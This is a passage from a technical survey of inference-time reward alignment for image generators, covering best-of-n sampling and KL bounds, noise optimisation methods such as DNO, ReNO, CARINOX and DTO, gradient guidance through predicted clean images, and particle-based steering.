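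Best-of-n also gets nearly as much reward as any method could for the same KL divergence. The optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution, q(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), which maximises reward minus λ times KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that best-of-n comes close to this optimum for large n if the rewards are bounded.

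Recent work has mostly refined the advice on how large n should be. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows why the reward score isn't enough to choose n. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the score kept rising with n while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this decline can happen whenever n is too large, and that a well-chosen n is optimal only under strict conditions. The guarantees possible for any method depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the original model already gives to good outputs. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by win rate instead of average reward. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal, though a large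 n still leads to reward hacking.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of preference data. It grows like √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget, so raising K beyond roughly ln M nats brings no benefit and risks reward hacking. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score followed √(ln M) closely. Plain ln M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically.

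The rule held for both best-of-n and the tilted distribution. But Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilted distribution by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt, which can't shift the distribution by more than ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the rule holds at the larger distances that training can reach.

The number of samples needed to replace training varies enormously between tasks. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes a study by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on a single try, but the original model did better when both had many tries. That comparison counts a problem as solved if any try succeeds, and an imperfect reward model won't always pick out the successful one.

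*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the crossover in maths came at 100 to 1,000 samples. For its own task, writing code that draws a picture, it estimates a crossover between 1 million and 100 million samples. That estimate extrapolates fitted lines far beyond the data, so only the rough size of the gap is informative. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) studies the same question in text-to-image models and expresses the value of a trained model as a number of samples from its base model.

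### A worked example with a gradient

The search in these studies never follows the reward's gradient. The illustrative linear reward from the previous section, r(z) = g · z, shows what following it would change. If g has length 1, the score of a random z follows a standard normal distribution, so one unit of reward is one standard deviation.

Best-of-n keeps the largest of n standard normal draws. For n = 100 the average gain is 2.51, at a KL of 3.6 nats.

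Noise optimisation takes steps along the gradient g. Steps with a total length of δ move every z to z + δg. This shifts the distribution's mean by δ without changing its shape, so the reward rises by δ. The KL between the original and shifted Gaussians is δ²/2, which means the same KL of 3.6 nats allows a shift of √(2 × 3.615) = 2.69.

| Samples n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from a shift at the same KL |
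|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.86 | 5.06 |
| about 10²³ | about 52 | 10 | 10.2 |

No method could improve on the last column. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(r/λ) gives another Gaussian whose mean has shifted by 1/λ, so the shifted distribution is exactly the tilted one. Mroueh proves more generally that if the original scores have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ·√(2·KL). The shift reaches this bound, and best-of-100 reaches 93% of it. The gradient therefore adds little reward at the same KL.

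The gradient reduces the computation needed for large shifts. A shift of 10 is a distance of 50 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10²³ samples to gain as much. Noise optimisation gets there in ten steps of length 1, or in a single step of length 10, since the gradient is constant here. The 250-nat summariser shows that training a language model can cover such distances too, but in an image generator a search can cover them for one image with the weights frozen.

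### What the example leaves out

Real rewards are curved; HPSv2, for instance, can never exceed 100. The gradient also changes direction as z moves, so the search has to recompute it at every step and can't take one large step. Different starting points then move in different directions, and the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian.

A linear reward has no local optima, but with a real generator, noise optimisation can stop at a point where no small change helps, even though another starting noise would have led to a better image. Best-of-n doesn't get stuck like this because each draw is independent of the last. Mroueh's ceiling also depends on Gaussian tails, and it rises if high scores are more common than a Gaussian predicts.

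The most serious omission is reward-model error. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent Gaussian error, each contributing half the variance. The expected gain in quality is then half the gain in score, by a formula that Gao and colleagues derive, so a shift of 10 improves quality by 5. In this model, more optimisation always improves quality. But Gao and colleagues observed the gold score falling, so their proxies' errors can't have been of this kind. They mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy had learned from, and a longer move makes such outputs more common.

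Huang and colleagues' theory indicates how quickly the guarantees weaken as coverage gets worse. They measure coverage by C, the average of q/p over outputs drawn from the target distribution q, where p is the original model's distribution and a larger C means poorer coverage. In the worst case, every method falls short of the target's true reward by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's outputs.

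For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about 50 at n = 100. For a shift of δ, it is e^(δ²), or about 1,400 at the same KL as best-of-100 (3.6 nats), because the shift makes some rare outputs far more than 100 times as likely. Two methods with equal KL can therefore differ in how exposed they are to errors in the reward model. For a shift of 10, C exceeds 10⁴³, so the reward model's accuracy on ordinary images no longer guarantees accuracy on the shifted outputs.

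Aouad and colleagues' rule is a similar reason for caution. Even for the 798,090 choices collected for HPSv2, ln M is less than 14, so 50 nats would be several times what the data can support if the rule carried over to images. But their theory assumes that each output's quality is independent of every other's, and a reward model that generalises well between images might support more.

### Four assumptions to test on image generators

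The language-model conclusion rests on four assumptions, all of them reasonable for best-of-n and reinforcement learning on text.

1. Search is weak. The evidence that search moves the distribution only a little comes from best-of-n, which stayed within about 10 nats even in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment. It doesn't cover a search that moves the noise 50 nats.

2. The number of samples limits search. This holds for independent draws, because each one starts from scratch. A search that keeps changing the same noise can build on its earlier progress. Even gradient-free search can do this, although its steps are much less well aimed.

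3. Only training uses gradients. PPO's gradient is a score-function gradient, so Gao and colleagues' curves describe proxy errors that sampled text happened to run into. When a search or a training run backpropagates through the reward model, it can move straight towards such errors, so the decline may come sooner or look different.

4. KL can be read off the procedure. For best-of-n it follows from n. For reinforcement learning on text, researchers average ln(q/p) over samples, since both models give exact probabilities. Noise optimisation on a curved reward offers no such shortcut, because the KL depends on how the search stretches and squeezes the whole cloud of starting points. If every starting point ended at the same optimum, the KL would be infinite. A network that learns to correct the noise needs a calculation of its own. Even a correct figure for the noise is only an upper bound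 for the images, since different noise can produce the same picture.

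## Optimising the noise of a single image

For a given prompt, noise optimisation runs as follows:

1. Draw z from N(0, I).
2. Generate the image G(z, prompt).
3. Score the image, and store it if its score is the highest so far.
4. Backpropagate the score through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising steps to get its gradient with respect to z.
5. Move z a small distance along the gradient.
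6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the stored image.

Storing the highest-scoring image guards against steps that overshoot and lower the score. The first candidate comes from the unmodified noise, so the result never scores below the image the generator would have made without optimisation. Most methods also keep z typical of Gaussian noise, for example by adding a penalty or rescaling z to its original length.

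### Backpropagating through fifty steps

Backpropagation reuses the intermediate results of the forward pass, and a denoising network produces many of them. Storing them all makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of sampling steps, as *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) points out.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by repeating some of the computation. During generation, the computer stores only the latent that enters each denoising step, which takes about 3 MB in total for Stable Diffusion at 50 steps. The backward pass starts at the last step and works back to the first. At each step, it runs the network again on the stored latent to recover the intermediate results, computes the gradient, and then discards those results. The computer therefore holds the intermediate results of only one step at a time, but it has to run one extra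 network pass per step. With checkpointing, Tang and colleagues optimised 50-step sampling in 15 to 20 GB of graphics memory.

Invertible sampling avoids storing even the latents. The EDICT sampler denoises two linked copies of the latent so that every step can be reversed exactly, which lets the backward pass reconstruct each input from its output. However, the latents are small, so this saves little more memory than checkpointing, and it takes more computation. *DITTO* (2024), which applies noise optimisation to music, reports that EDICT with checkpointing needs four times as many network calls as ordinary backpropagation, and EDICT with inversion needs six times as many.

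Long chains can also distort the gradient, which is multiplied by one Jacobian per step. Over 50 steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% at each step would leave only 0.5% of its length, while stretching it by 10% would make it 117 times as long. Rescaling can correct the overall length, and optimisers such as Adam scale the update to each entry of z according to the size of its recent gradients. But if the chain shrinks some directions and stretches others, a few directions dominate the result, and rescaling the whole gradient doesn't correct this.

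### DOODL and D-Flow

DOODL, the method from *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization*, brought this search to text-to-image models in 2023. The usual method had been classifier guidance, a form of gradient guidance that scores predictions made during sampling. DOODL instead scores the finished image and backpropagates through the whole sampling chain to the starting latent. It samples with EDICT, but according to *DITTO*, DOODL's released code relies on checkpointing and doesn't use EDICT's invertibility.

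Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, applied the same idea to flow-matching models. Their tasks included designing molecules and inverse problems, such as recovering an image from a degraded copy. They also offered a reason to change the noise and not the pixels. With J again the generator's Jacobian and ∇r the reward's gradient, a small step of size η changes the noise by η · Jᵀ · ∇r, so the image changes by about

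η · J · Jᵀ · ∇r

*Spanning Diffusion and Flow-based Posterior Sampling via Exact Gaussian Conditioning* (2026) writes D-Flow's update in essentially this form. The factor J · Jᵀ, which also appeared in Hybrid-2, favours changes that the generator makes readily and suppresses those it can hardly make, such as pixel patterns that score highly under the reward model but never occur in pictures. Ben-Hamu and colleagues describe this as projecting the gradient onto the data manifold, roughly the set of realistic images.

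An experiment in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is consistent with this explanation. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and HPSv2 as the reward, gradient steps on the finished image raised HPSv2 from 23.5 to 34.1. Optimising the noise with Tang and colleagues' method gave almost the same score, 33.7. But on ImageReward, which neither method optimised, the directly edited images averaged 0.26 and the noise-optimised images 0.59.

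### Why a small step raises the expected reward

Tang and colleagues call their method Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). They prove that gradient steps raise the average reward if the steps are small enough. Write R(z) for the score of the image made from z, and assume that R is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance z moves. A standard result then gives, for any two noise arrays z and z′,

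R(z′) ≥ R(z) + ∇R(z) · (z′ − z) − (L/2) · ‖z′ − z‖²

The first two terms on the right predict the new score as if R were a straight slope. The last term limits how far the curvature of R can pull the score below that prediction. Substituting a gradient step of size ℓ, z′ = z + ℓ · ∇R(z), gives

R(z′) ≥ R(z) + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) · ‖∇R(z)‖²

The bracket is positive whenever ℓ is below 2/L, so the score rises unless the gradient is zero. For example, with L = 10 and a gradient of length 1, a step size of 0.1 raises the score by at least 0.05, while a step size of 0.3 is not guaranteed to raise it. The inequality holds for every z, so it also holds on average over all starting noise, which is how Tang and colleagues state it.

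Users can't choose a step size from the theorem, because nobody knows L for a real generator. The theorem also covers only plain gradient steps, whereas Tang and colleagues used Adam in their experiments.

The improvement stops when the gradient reaches zero, which can happen in three ways. The reward may be flat around the current image, changes to the noise may no longer change the image, or they may change it only in ways that don't affect the reward. Tang and colleagues illustrate the last case with a model that generates points on a horizontal line and a reward equal to a point's height, which no change to the noise can raise. In another toy example, they optimised samples from a ring-shaped distribution for a reward with many peaks. The samples gathered at different local peaks, so the theorem's steady improvement doesn't lead every sample to the best image.

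### Optimising the noise of every step

DOODL and D-Flow optimise only the starting noise. DNO uses a stochastic sampler and also optimises the noise added at every step, so with 50 steps it adjusts about 50 times as many numbers. The extra variables add little computation, because the same backward pass returns the gradients for all of them. Optimising all of the noise raised the score in fewer iterations in Tang and colleagues' experiments, both on the ring and on Stable Diffusion with the LAION aesthetic predictor.

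Their explanation is that the added noise gives finer control over the image. They show that a deterministic sampler is the special case of a stochastic sampler where a formula fixes the noise at each step. The best score reachable by choosing all the noise freely is therefore at least as high as the best reachable by choosing only the starting noise.

That argument is about the best attainable score, not speed. The theorem may explain the speed, since the guaranteed gain is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and each additional noise array adds to that length. Noise added late in sampling also goes through fewer network passes before reaching the image, so its gradient has fewer chances to shrink or explode. Neither reason is a proof, since L can change with the sampler.

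DNO still takes minutes per image. On an A800 graphics card, it raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.75 in one minute and to 7.20 in three. Using fewer sampling steps helped because it left time for more iterations. In one minute, the score reached 6.38 with 25 steps and 6.77 with 20.

### ReNO and one-step generators

ReNO, a method by Eyring and colleagues, uses one-step generators, so the gradient passes through the reward models, the decoder and a single run of the denoising network. This removes the long product of Jacobians and most of the memory problem.

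ReNO maximises a weighted sum of four scores:

1.0 · ImageReward + 5.0 · HPSv2 + 0.05 · PickScore + 1.0 · CLIPScore

CLIPScore is the similarity between the prompt and the image computed by plain CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences. The weights partly compensate for the scores' different scales. For example, HPSv2 mostly ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 here, and PickScore from 20 to 30.

The search runs for 50 iterations. If the gradient is longer than 0.1, ReNO shortens it to 0.1 (gradient clipping). It then multiplies the gradient by a learning rate of 5 and adds 0.9 times the previous movement (momentum). For a 512 × 512 image, the noise z has a length of about 128, and each new gradient contributes at most 0.5 to the movement. A sudden steep region in the reward therefore can't move the noise far, and the final image usually keeps much of the original composition.

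Eyring and colleagues tested ReNO on GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector that is not part of the reward checks the images, so a higher GenEval score is better evidence of improvement than a higher reward. The score rose from 0.49 to 0.62 for SD-Turbo and from 0.64 to 0.72 for FLUX-schnell, a generator with 12 billion parameters. For FLUX-schnell, they optimised the noise with one sampling step and then generated the final image from it with four, which suggests that noise optimised for one sampler can also work with another sampler of the same model.

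The gains were uneven. SD-Turbo's score rose from 0.38 to 0.60 for counting objects but only from 0.07 to 0.12 for positioning them. Eyring and colleagues also found that quite different generators had similar scores after optimisation. They suspect that the reward models' limited ability to interpret complex scenes constrains all of the generators.

In a user study with more than 1,000 prompts, crowd workers preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in up to 77% of comparisons, and to SDXL with 50 sampling steps in more than 60%. They preferred HyperSDXL with ReNO to Stable Diffusion 3 in 54% of comparisons. Eyring and colleagues caution that such ratings can be noisy.

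ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, depending on the generator and the image size. Eyring and colleagues compared it with DOODL, using CLIPScore as the only reward. DOODL took 20 minutes per image with the 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1 and raised CLIPScore by 0.03. ReNO took 10 seconds with SD-Turbo and raised it by 0.12. With all four rewards, ReNO took 20 seconds. Each DOODL iteration took 120 times as long as a ReNO iteration, which is plausible because 50 steps of EDICT with checkpointing require about 200 network calls, while ReNO requires one.

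Optimising the noise made SD-Turbo's images for the same prompt slightly more varied. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 starting points for each of 110 prompts and compared them using DINO, a network that measures visual similarity. The average similarity between images for the same prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.71 after optimisation.

### Choosing the settings

Users of noise optimisation must choose how many iterations to run, how far to move the noise in each one, which rewards to use and how many starting points to try.

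Most of the benefit comes in the early iterations. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, found that prompt-following with one-step generators improved up to about 50 iterations, then levelled off or declined slightly in some categories. Further iterations mainly increase the risk of reward hacking. A user with less time can stop sooner, since SD-Turbo with ReNO followed prompts better after about 7 seconds than SDXL did in the same time.

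**Learning rate.** A rate that is too low wastes iterations, and one that is too high overshoots or turns the image into a different picture. The right value depends on the generator, the reward, the optimiser and the norm of the noise. *Spanning Diffusion and Flow-based Posterior Sampling via Exact Gaussian Conditioning* notes that D-Flow's step size needs tuning for each problem. ReNO doubles its learning rate for 1024 × 1024 images, whose noise vector has about twice the norm (256 instead of 128).

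Moving the noise a surprisingly small distance can be enough. *CARINOX* specifies a learning rate of 1 and clips the gradients of four rewards to 0.01 each. Taken literally, these settings let the rewards move z by at most 2 in 50 iterations.

**Rewards.** A single reward is cheaper and easier to tune, but each has blind spots. Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with different rewards and measured how often objects had the right colour, along with the LAION aesthetic score:

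| Reward used for optimisation | Colour accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain SD-Turbo) | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

Optimising ImageReward alone produced nearly all the gain in colour accuracy but slightly lowered the aesthetic score. Adding the other three rewards mainly preserved the images' aesthetic quality. When Eyring and colleagues left out one reward at a time with SD-Turbo, the omitted reward still rose for 80% to 95% of the images, so most of the improvement was not specific to one reward model.

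Kasaei and colleagues chose their rewards more systematically. They compared 12 automatic scores with human ratings in eight categories, such as colour, counting and spatial relations, and no score was best in every category. They picked the four that most often ranked among the top three: ImageReward, HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2) and two scores based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image. CLIPScore, one of ReNO's four rewards, never ranked among the top three.

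If one reward has much steeper gradients than the others, it will set the direction of their combined gradient, even if the sum is clipped. At the first iteration, the gradient of one question-based score had an average length of 39, against 2.4 for HPS. *CARINOX* therefore clips each gradient separately before adding them. In the examples Kasaei and colleagues show, images made without this step had the right objects and colours but looked waxy and distorted.

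**Starting points.** Gradient steps refine the image near its starting point and may never add an object that was missing from the start. *Dflow-SUR* (2025), which optimises noise to design aerodynamic shapes, needs several starting points to obtain varied designs. *CARINOX* draws five noise arrays, optimises each for 50 iterations and keeps the image with the highest combined reward.

Seven annotators rated how well images for 200 prompts matched the text, on a scale that Kasaei and colleagues converted to 0 to 1. SD-Turbo averaged 0.46 on its own and 0.62 with ReNO. The *CARINOX* rewards and clipping raised the average to 0.67 with one starting point and 0.75 with five. For SDXL-Turbo, the corresponding averages were 0.62, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79. The annotators' ratings are more informative here than the automatic benchmark, because Kasaei and colleagues had used that benchmark's own human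 ratings to choose their rewards, and because it scores some categories by asking a model questions about the image, much as two of the rewards do.

With five starting points on SD-Turbo, *CARINOX* took 60 seconds and 33 GB of memory, compared with 20 seconds and 15 GB for ReNO. Both methods also made the images statistically less like real photographs. FID, which increases with that difference, rose from 8.1 for plain SD-Turbo to 10.1 with ReNO and 12.9 with *CARINOX*. Kasaei and colleagues call the loss minimal, but an increase of about 60% is too large for that description.

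### Going around the denoising network

One-step generators reduce the computation needed for the gradient by shortening the chain. Direct Trajectory Optimization (DTO), published in November 2026, keeps the long chain but avoids differentiating through the network. It treats the network's noise predictions as variables and optimises them along with the starting noise. In a deterministic sampler, the finished latent is a weighted sum of the starting noise and all the predictions, so the gradient for each of them is a multiple of the gradient at the finished latent.

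Changing the predictions freely would soon ruin the image, so DTO runs the sampler again after each gradient step and blends the optimised predictions with fresh ones from the network. The optimised share rises from 0 to a half during the first half of sampling, after which DTO uses only the optimised predictions. DTO may therefore produce an image that the generator could not have made from any starting noise, so it loses some of the protection that D-Flow's filter provides.

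| Method | Generator | Sampling steps | What the search changes | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 50 | Starting latent | 20 min | 40 GB |
| DNO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 | Starting noise and the noise of every step | 3–5 min | 15–20 GB |
| ReNO | SD-Turbo | 1 | Starting noise | 20 s | 15 GB |
| CARINOX | SD-Turbo | 1 | Starting noise, from five starting points | 60 s | 33 GB |
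| DTO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 | Starting noise and the network's predictions | 17 s | 11 GB |

These times come from different graphics cards and are only roughly comparable. The DTO paper reports that DNO took 427 seconds on the same H100 card, about 26 times as long as DTO.

With HPSv2 as the reward, ten iterations of DTO raised the score from 29.7 to 43.8 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 31.0 to 41.0 for the larger FLUX.1-dev. DTO also raised the score of a distilled four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 30.2 to 45.9.

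Much of this gain seems to be specific to HPSv2. The five unmodified generators in these tests averaged between 23 and 31, so scores above 40 are far outside the normal range. For Stable Diffusion 3, ImageReward rose only from 1.11 to 1.29, which was not significantly better than best-of-10. Human raters preferred DTO, but the main test involved only two annotators and 50 images per method. Their average ratings for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a five-point scale were 3.00 on its own, 3.33 with DNO and 3.60 with DTO.

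The blending was essential. Without it, HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose to 44.5 instead of 40.8, but ImageReward fell below the unmodified generator's score and FID worsened from 131 to 236.

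## Steering the denoising steps with the reward gradient

Gradient guidance adjusts the latent during a single generation, whereas noise optimisation generates an image, scores it, adjusts the noise and starts again. At each denoising step, the sampler also moves the half-finished latent a little in the direction that should raise the final reward. This is difficult because the image to be scored doesn't exist yet.

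### Guidance with a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used guidance to make a general image generator produce a chosen class, such as corgis. They trained a classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate p(y | x_t), the probability that a noisy image x_t belongs to class y. By Bayes' rule, the next latent should then follow

p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ∝ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · p(y | x_{t−1})

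The first factor is the stochastic sampler's usual Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ_t². Over the short distance that one step covers, log p(y | x) is close to a straight line with some gradient g. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line only shifts its mean, so the guided sampler draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ + s · σ_t² · g and the same variance. Bayes' rule gives s = 1, and a larger s strengthens the guidance. With ODE sampling, the gradient changes the network's noise prediction instead:

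ε̂ → ε̂ − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

In practice, s = 1 was too weak for a generator trained without class labels. The classifier gave the intended classes a probability of about 50%, but the images didn't look like those classes. FID, where lower is better, was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at s = 1 and 12.0 at s = 10. Guidance at s = 10 also reduced variety. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real images a generator covers, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44.

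Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that classifier guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images, and that following the classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it. Their alternative runs the generator with and without the label or prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Most text-to-image models now use this method to follow prompts more closely, but it provides no way to use a separate reward model.

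### Scoring a predicted image

The reward models introduced earlier learned from clean images, so their scores for noisy ones mean little. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, therefore score the clean image that the network's noise prediction implies:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

This one-step estimate is available at every step, and any differentiable reward can score it. The modified update is

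ε̂ → ε̂ − s_t · ∇_{x_t} r(x̂₀)

where s_t is the guidance strength. Flow-matching models use the same gradient, but the sampler adds it directly to the step, as *RadAG* describes. Either way, each step needs a backward pass through the reward model, the decoder and one run of the denoising network.

Bansal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion with CLIP, an image segmenter, a face recogniser and an object detector, none of which had been trained on noisy images. The simple update often produced artefacts, and no single guidance strength gave images that were both realistic and faithful to the guide. They therefore added noise back after each guided step and repeated the step, between 2 and 10 times depending on the task. They also tried changing x̂₀ directly with several gradient steps, then calculating the noise prediction that corresponds to the changed image. This method needs no backward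 pass through the denoising network. It helped a generator trained on ImageNet photographs put the right objects in the right places.

### What the gradient should be

A network trained with squared error learns to predict the mean, so the one-step estimate x̂₀ approximates E[x₀ | x_t], the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. At high noise, these images differ greatly, so their average is blurry.

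To see what a sampler should follow instead, suppose we want images from the tilted distribution q(x₀) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(r(x₀)/λ). Adding noise to these images gives the distribution that x_t should have at each noise level:

q_t(x_t) ∝ ∫ p(x₀) · exp(r(x₀)/λ) · p(x_t | x₀) dx₀ = p_t(x_t) · E[exp(r(x₀)/λ) | x_t]

The last step is Bayes' rule again. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log q_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + (1/λ) · ∇V_t(x_t), with V_t(x_t) = λ · log E[exp(r(x₀)/λ) | x_t]

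The unmodified network provides the first term, because ∇ log p_t equals −ε̂/√(1 − α_t). Guidance only has to add the second term. The soft value V_t, which is in the same units as the reward, measures the reward to expect from x_t, with extra weight on the best outcomes. If x_t has a 10% chance of a reward of 5 and otherwise earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, but V_t at λ = 1 is 2.76. As λ grows and guidance weakens, V_t approaches the average.

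Universal guidance replaces V_t(x_t) with r(x̂₀), the reward of the average image. If V_t is the plain average reward, this replacement is exact when r is linear. When r is nonlinear, the reward of the average image generally differs from the average reward. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) and other papers call this difference the Jensen gap.

### An example with two outcomes

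Suppose a clean image is a single number, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the reward is r = x₀². Both outcomes have reward 1, so V_t is 1 everywhere and the ideal guidance is zero.

At very high noise, x_t contains almost no information about x₀. The predicted mean is close to 0 and scores close to 0, although no outcome can score less than 1. The mean is tanh(√α_t · x_t/(1 − α_t)). At α_t = 0.1 and x_t = 1, it is 0.34, which scores 0.11, and the gradient of that score is 0.21. The sampler therefore pushes x_t further from zero, which only makes it certain earlier which outcome will occur. At α_t = 0.9, the mean at x_t = 1 is almost exactly 1 and the false gradient has practically vanished.

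With the opposite reward, r = −x₀², the mean of 0 scores better than either real outcome, so the gradient pulls x_t towards a value that never occurs.

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, gives a formula that explains these errors. In the notation used here, the gradient of the plain average reward is

∇E[r(x₀) | x_t] = √α_t/(1 − α_t) · Cov[x₀, r(x₀) | x_t]

The covariance shows which features go with a high reward among the images x_t could still become. If the network is exact, the gradient of r(x̂₀) is the same expression with r replaced by its tangent line at x̂₀. In the example, the true covariance is zero because r never varies, but the tangent to x² at 0.34 has a slope of 0.68. As the noise falls, the possible images become more alike, so the tangent fits the reward better and the error shrinks.

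### Better estimates of the future reward

One remedy is to average over several possible images. *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) draws several samples around the one-step estimate and uses all of them to compute the gradient. But the samples need to resemble real outcomes, and numbers drawn around 0 would still include values such as 0.3, which never occur in the two-outcome example. More realistic samples require running the remaining steps several times from x_t or training another network to imitate the result.

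Even perfect samples leave a bias if there are few of them. With one sample, the logarithm and the exponential in V_t cancel, so the sampler follows the reward of that sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the effect for a Gaussian generator. Suppose its outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − a)² and λ = 1. The tilted distribution then has mean 0.67a and variance 0.33. One-sample guidance instead gives mean 1.08a, past the point of highest reward, and variance 0.14, so it over-optimises even though the reward model has no error. Adding samples helps only slowly, since going from one sample to k moves the outputs by at most an amount proportional to √(ln k).

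*Steepest Guidance* (2026) avoids this bias by following the gradient of the average reward, with no logarithm. It weights each sample's score-function gradient by that sample's reward, so it doesn't need the reward's gradient. As with other score-function methods, the estimate can be noisy when there are few samples.

The sampler can also run all the remaining steps, score the finished image and backpropagate through those steps to x_t. In the two-outcome example, the finished image scores 1 wherever the chain starts (except at exactly zero), so the false gradient disappears. But guiding every step of a 50-step sampler this way takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 forward passes through the network, plus the backward passes. Kim describes versions that need less compute because they simulate only five to ten steps ahead or use a flow map, which is a network trained to jump close to the finished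 image in one or a few passes.

This gradient is exact for the image that a deterministic sampler would produce from x_t, but it is not the gradient of V_t, because V_t averages the reward over many images. Kim shows that for Gaussian data, the deterministic-sampler gradient becomes far too large at high noise, where x_t should have little influence on the expected reward.

A learned value model predicts reward without generating images to score. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* introduces StitchVM, which joins the first layers of the denoising network to the later layers of a reward model and trains the result to predict a clean image's reward from its noisy latent. StitchVM must be trained for each reward, and its training images come from a dataset, so at high noise its predictions reflect those images more than the ones the generator would make for the prompt.

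### Weighting and resampling several chains

Particle methods run several chains at once and correct for poor early estimates. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Feynman–Kac steering, which gives each chain, or "particle", a series of weights. The sampler redraws the set of chains in proportion to these weights, but only at a few steps, because latents at neighbouring steps barely differ.

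*SteerX* (2025), which applies the method to 3D scenes, states that the weights along a chain must multiply to exp(r(x₀)/λ). A simple choice for each weight is exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the rise in predicted reward since the last resampling. Suppose the predicted reward of one chain out of four has risen by 1 while the others haven't changed, and λ = 0.5. The weights are then 7.4, 1, 1 and 1, so that chain gets an average of 2.8 of the four places.

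If a chain's early score, based on x̂₀, is too low, the later rise in its score cancels the error, because the total depends only on the finished image. The outputs therefore follow the tilted distribution when there are enough chains, even though the estimates are biased. But a chain dropped by mistake cannot be recovered, which is a problem when there are only a few.

Feynman–Kac steering uses only reward values, but particle methods can also use gradients. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler, from *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023), moves each chain along the gradient of the predicted reward and adjusts the chain's weight to account for the move. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) does the same, but multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, so unreliable early scores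 have little effect. The weighted outputs still converge to the tilted distribution as the number of chains grows, according to *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026).

ψ-Sampler, from *Psi-Sampler* (2025), uses the gradient to choose good starting noise before running a particle method. The obvious approach is to draw many noise arrays and keep those with the best predicted rewards, but this is best-of-n again. ψ-Sampler instead changes each array repeatedly with an algorithm called preconditioned Crank–Nicolson Langevin. A proposed change has the form

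z′ = ρ · z + √(1 − ρ²) · ξ + (1 − ρ) · ∇r(x̂₀)/λ

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is slightly below 1. Without the gradient, the first two terms would leave the distribution of z exactly N(0, I), so the noise keeps its usual length even with thousands of entries. The gradient shifts it towards a higher predicted reward. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the finite step size, so that after many steps z follows its original distribution reweighted by exp(r(x̂₀)/λ). These predictions come from pure noise, where x̂₀ is at its least reliable, so the particle stage that follows has to make up for their errors.

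Small changes can also leave z stuck near one good solution. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) runs several searches at different temperatures and lets them exchange positions. It reports better results than ψ-Sampler on prompts that specify a layout or how many objects to show.

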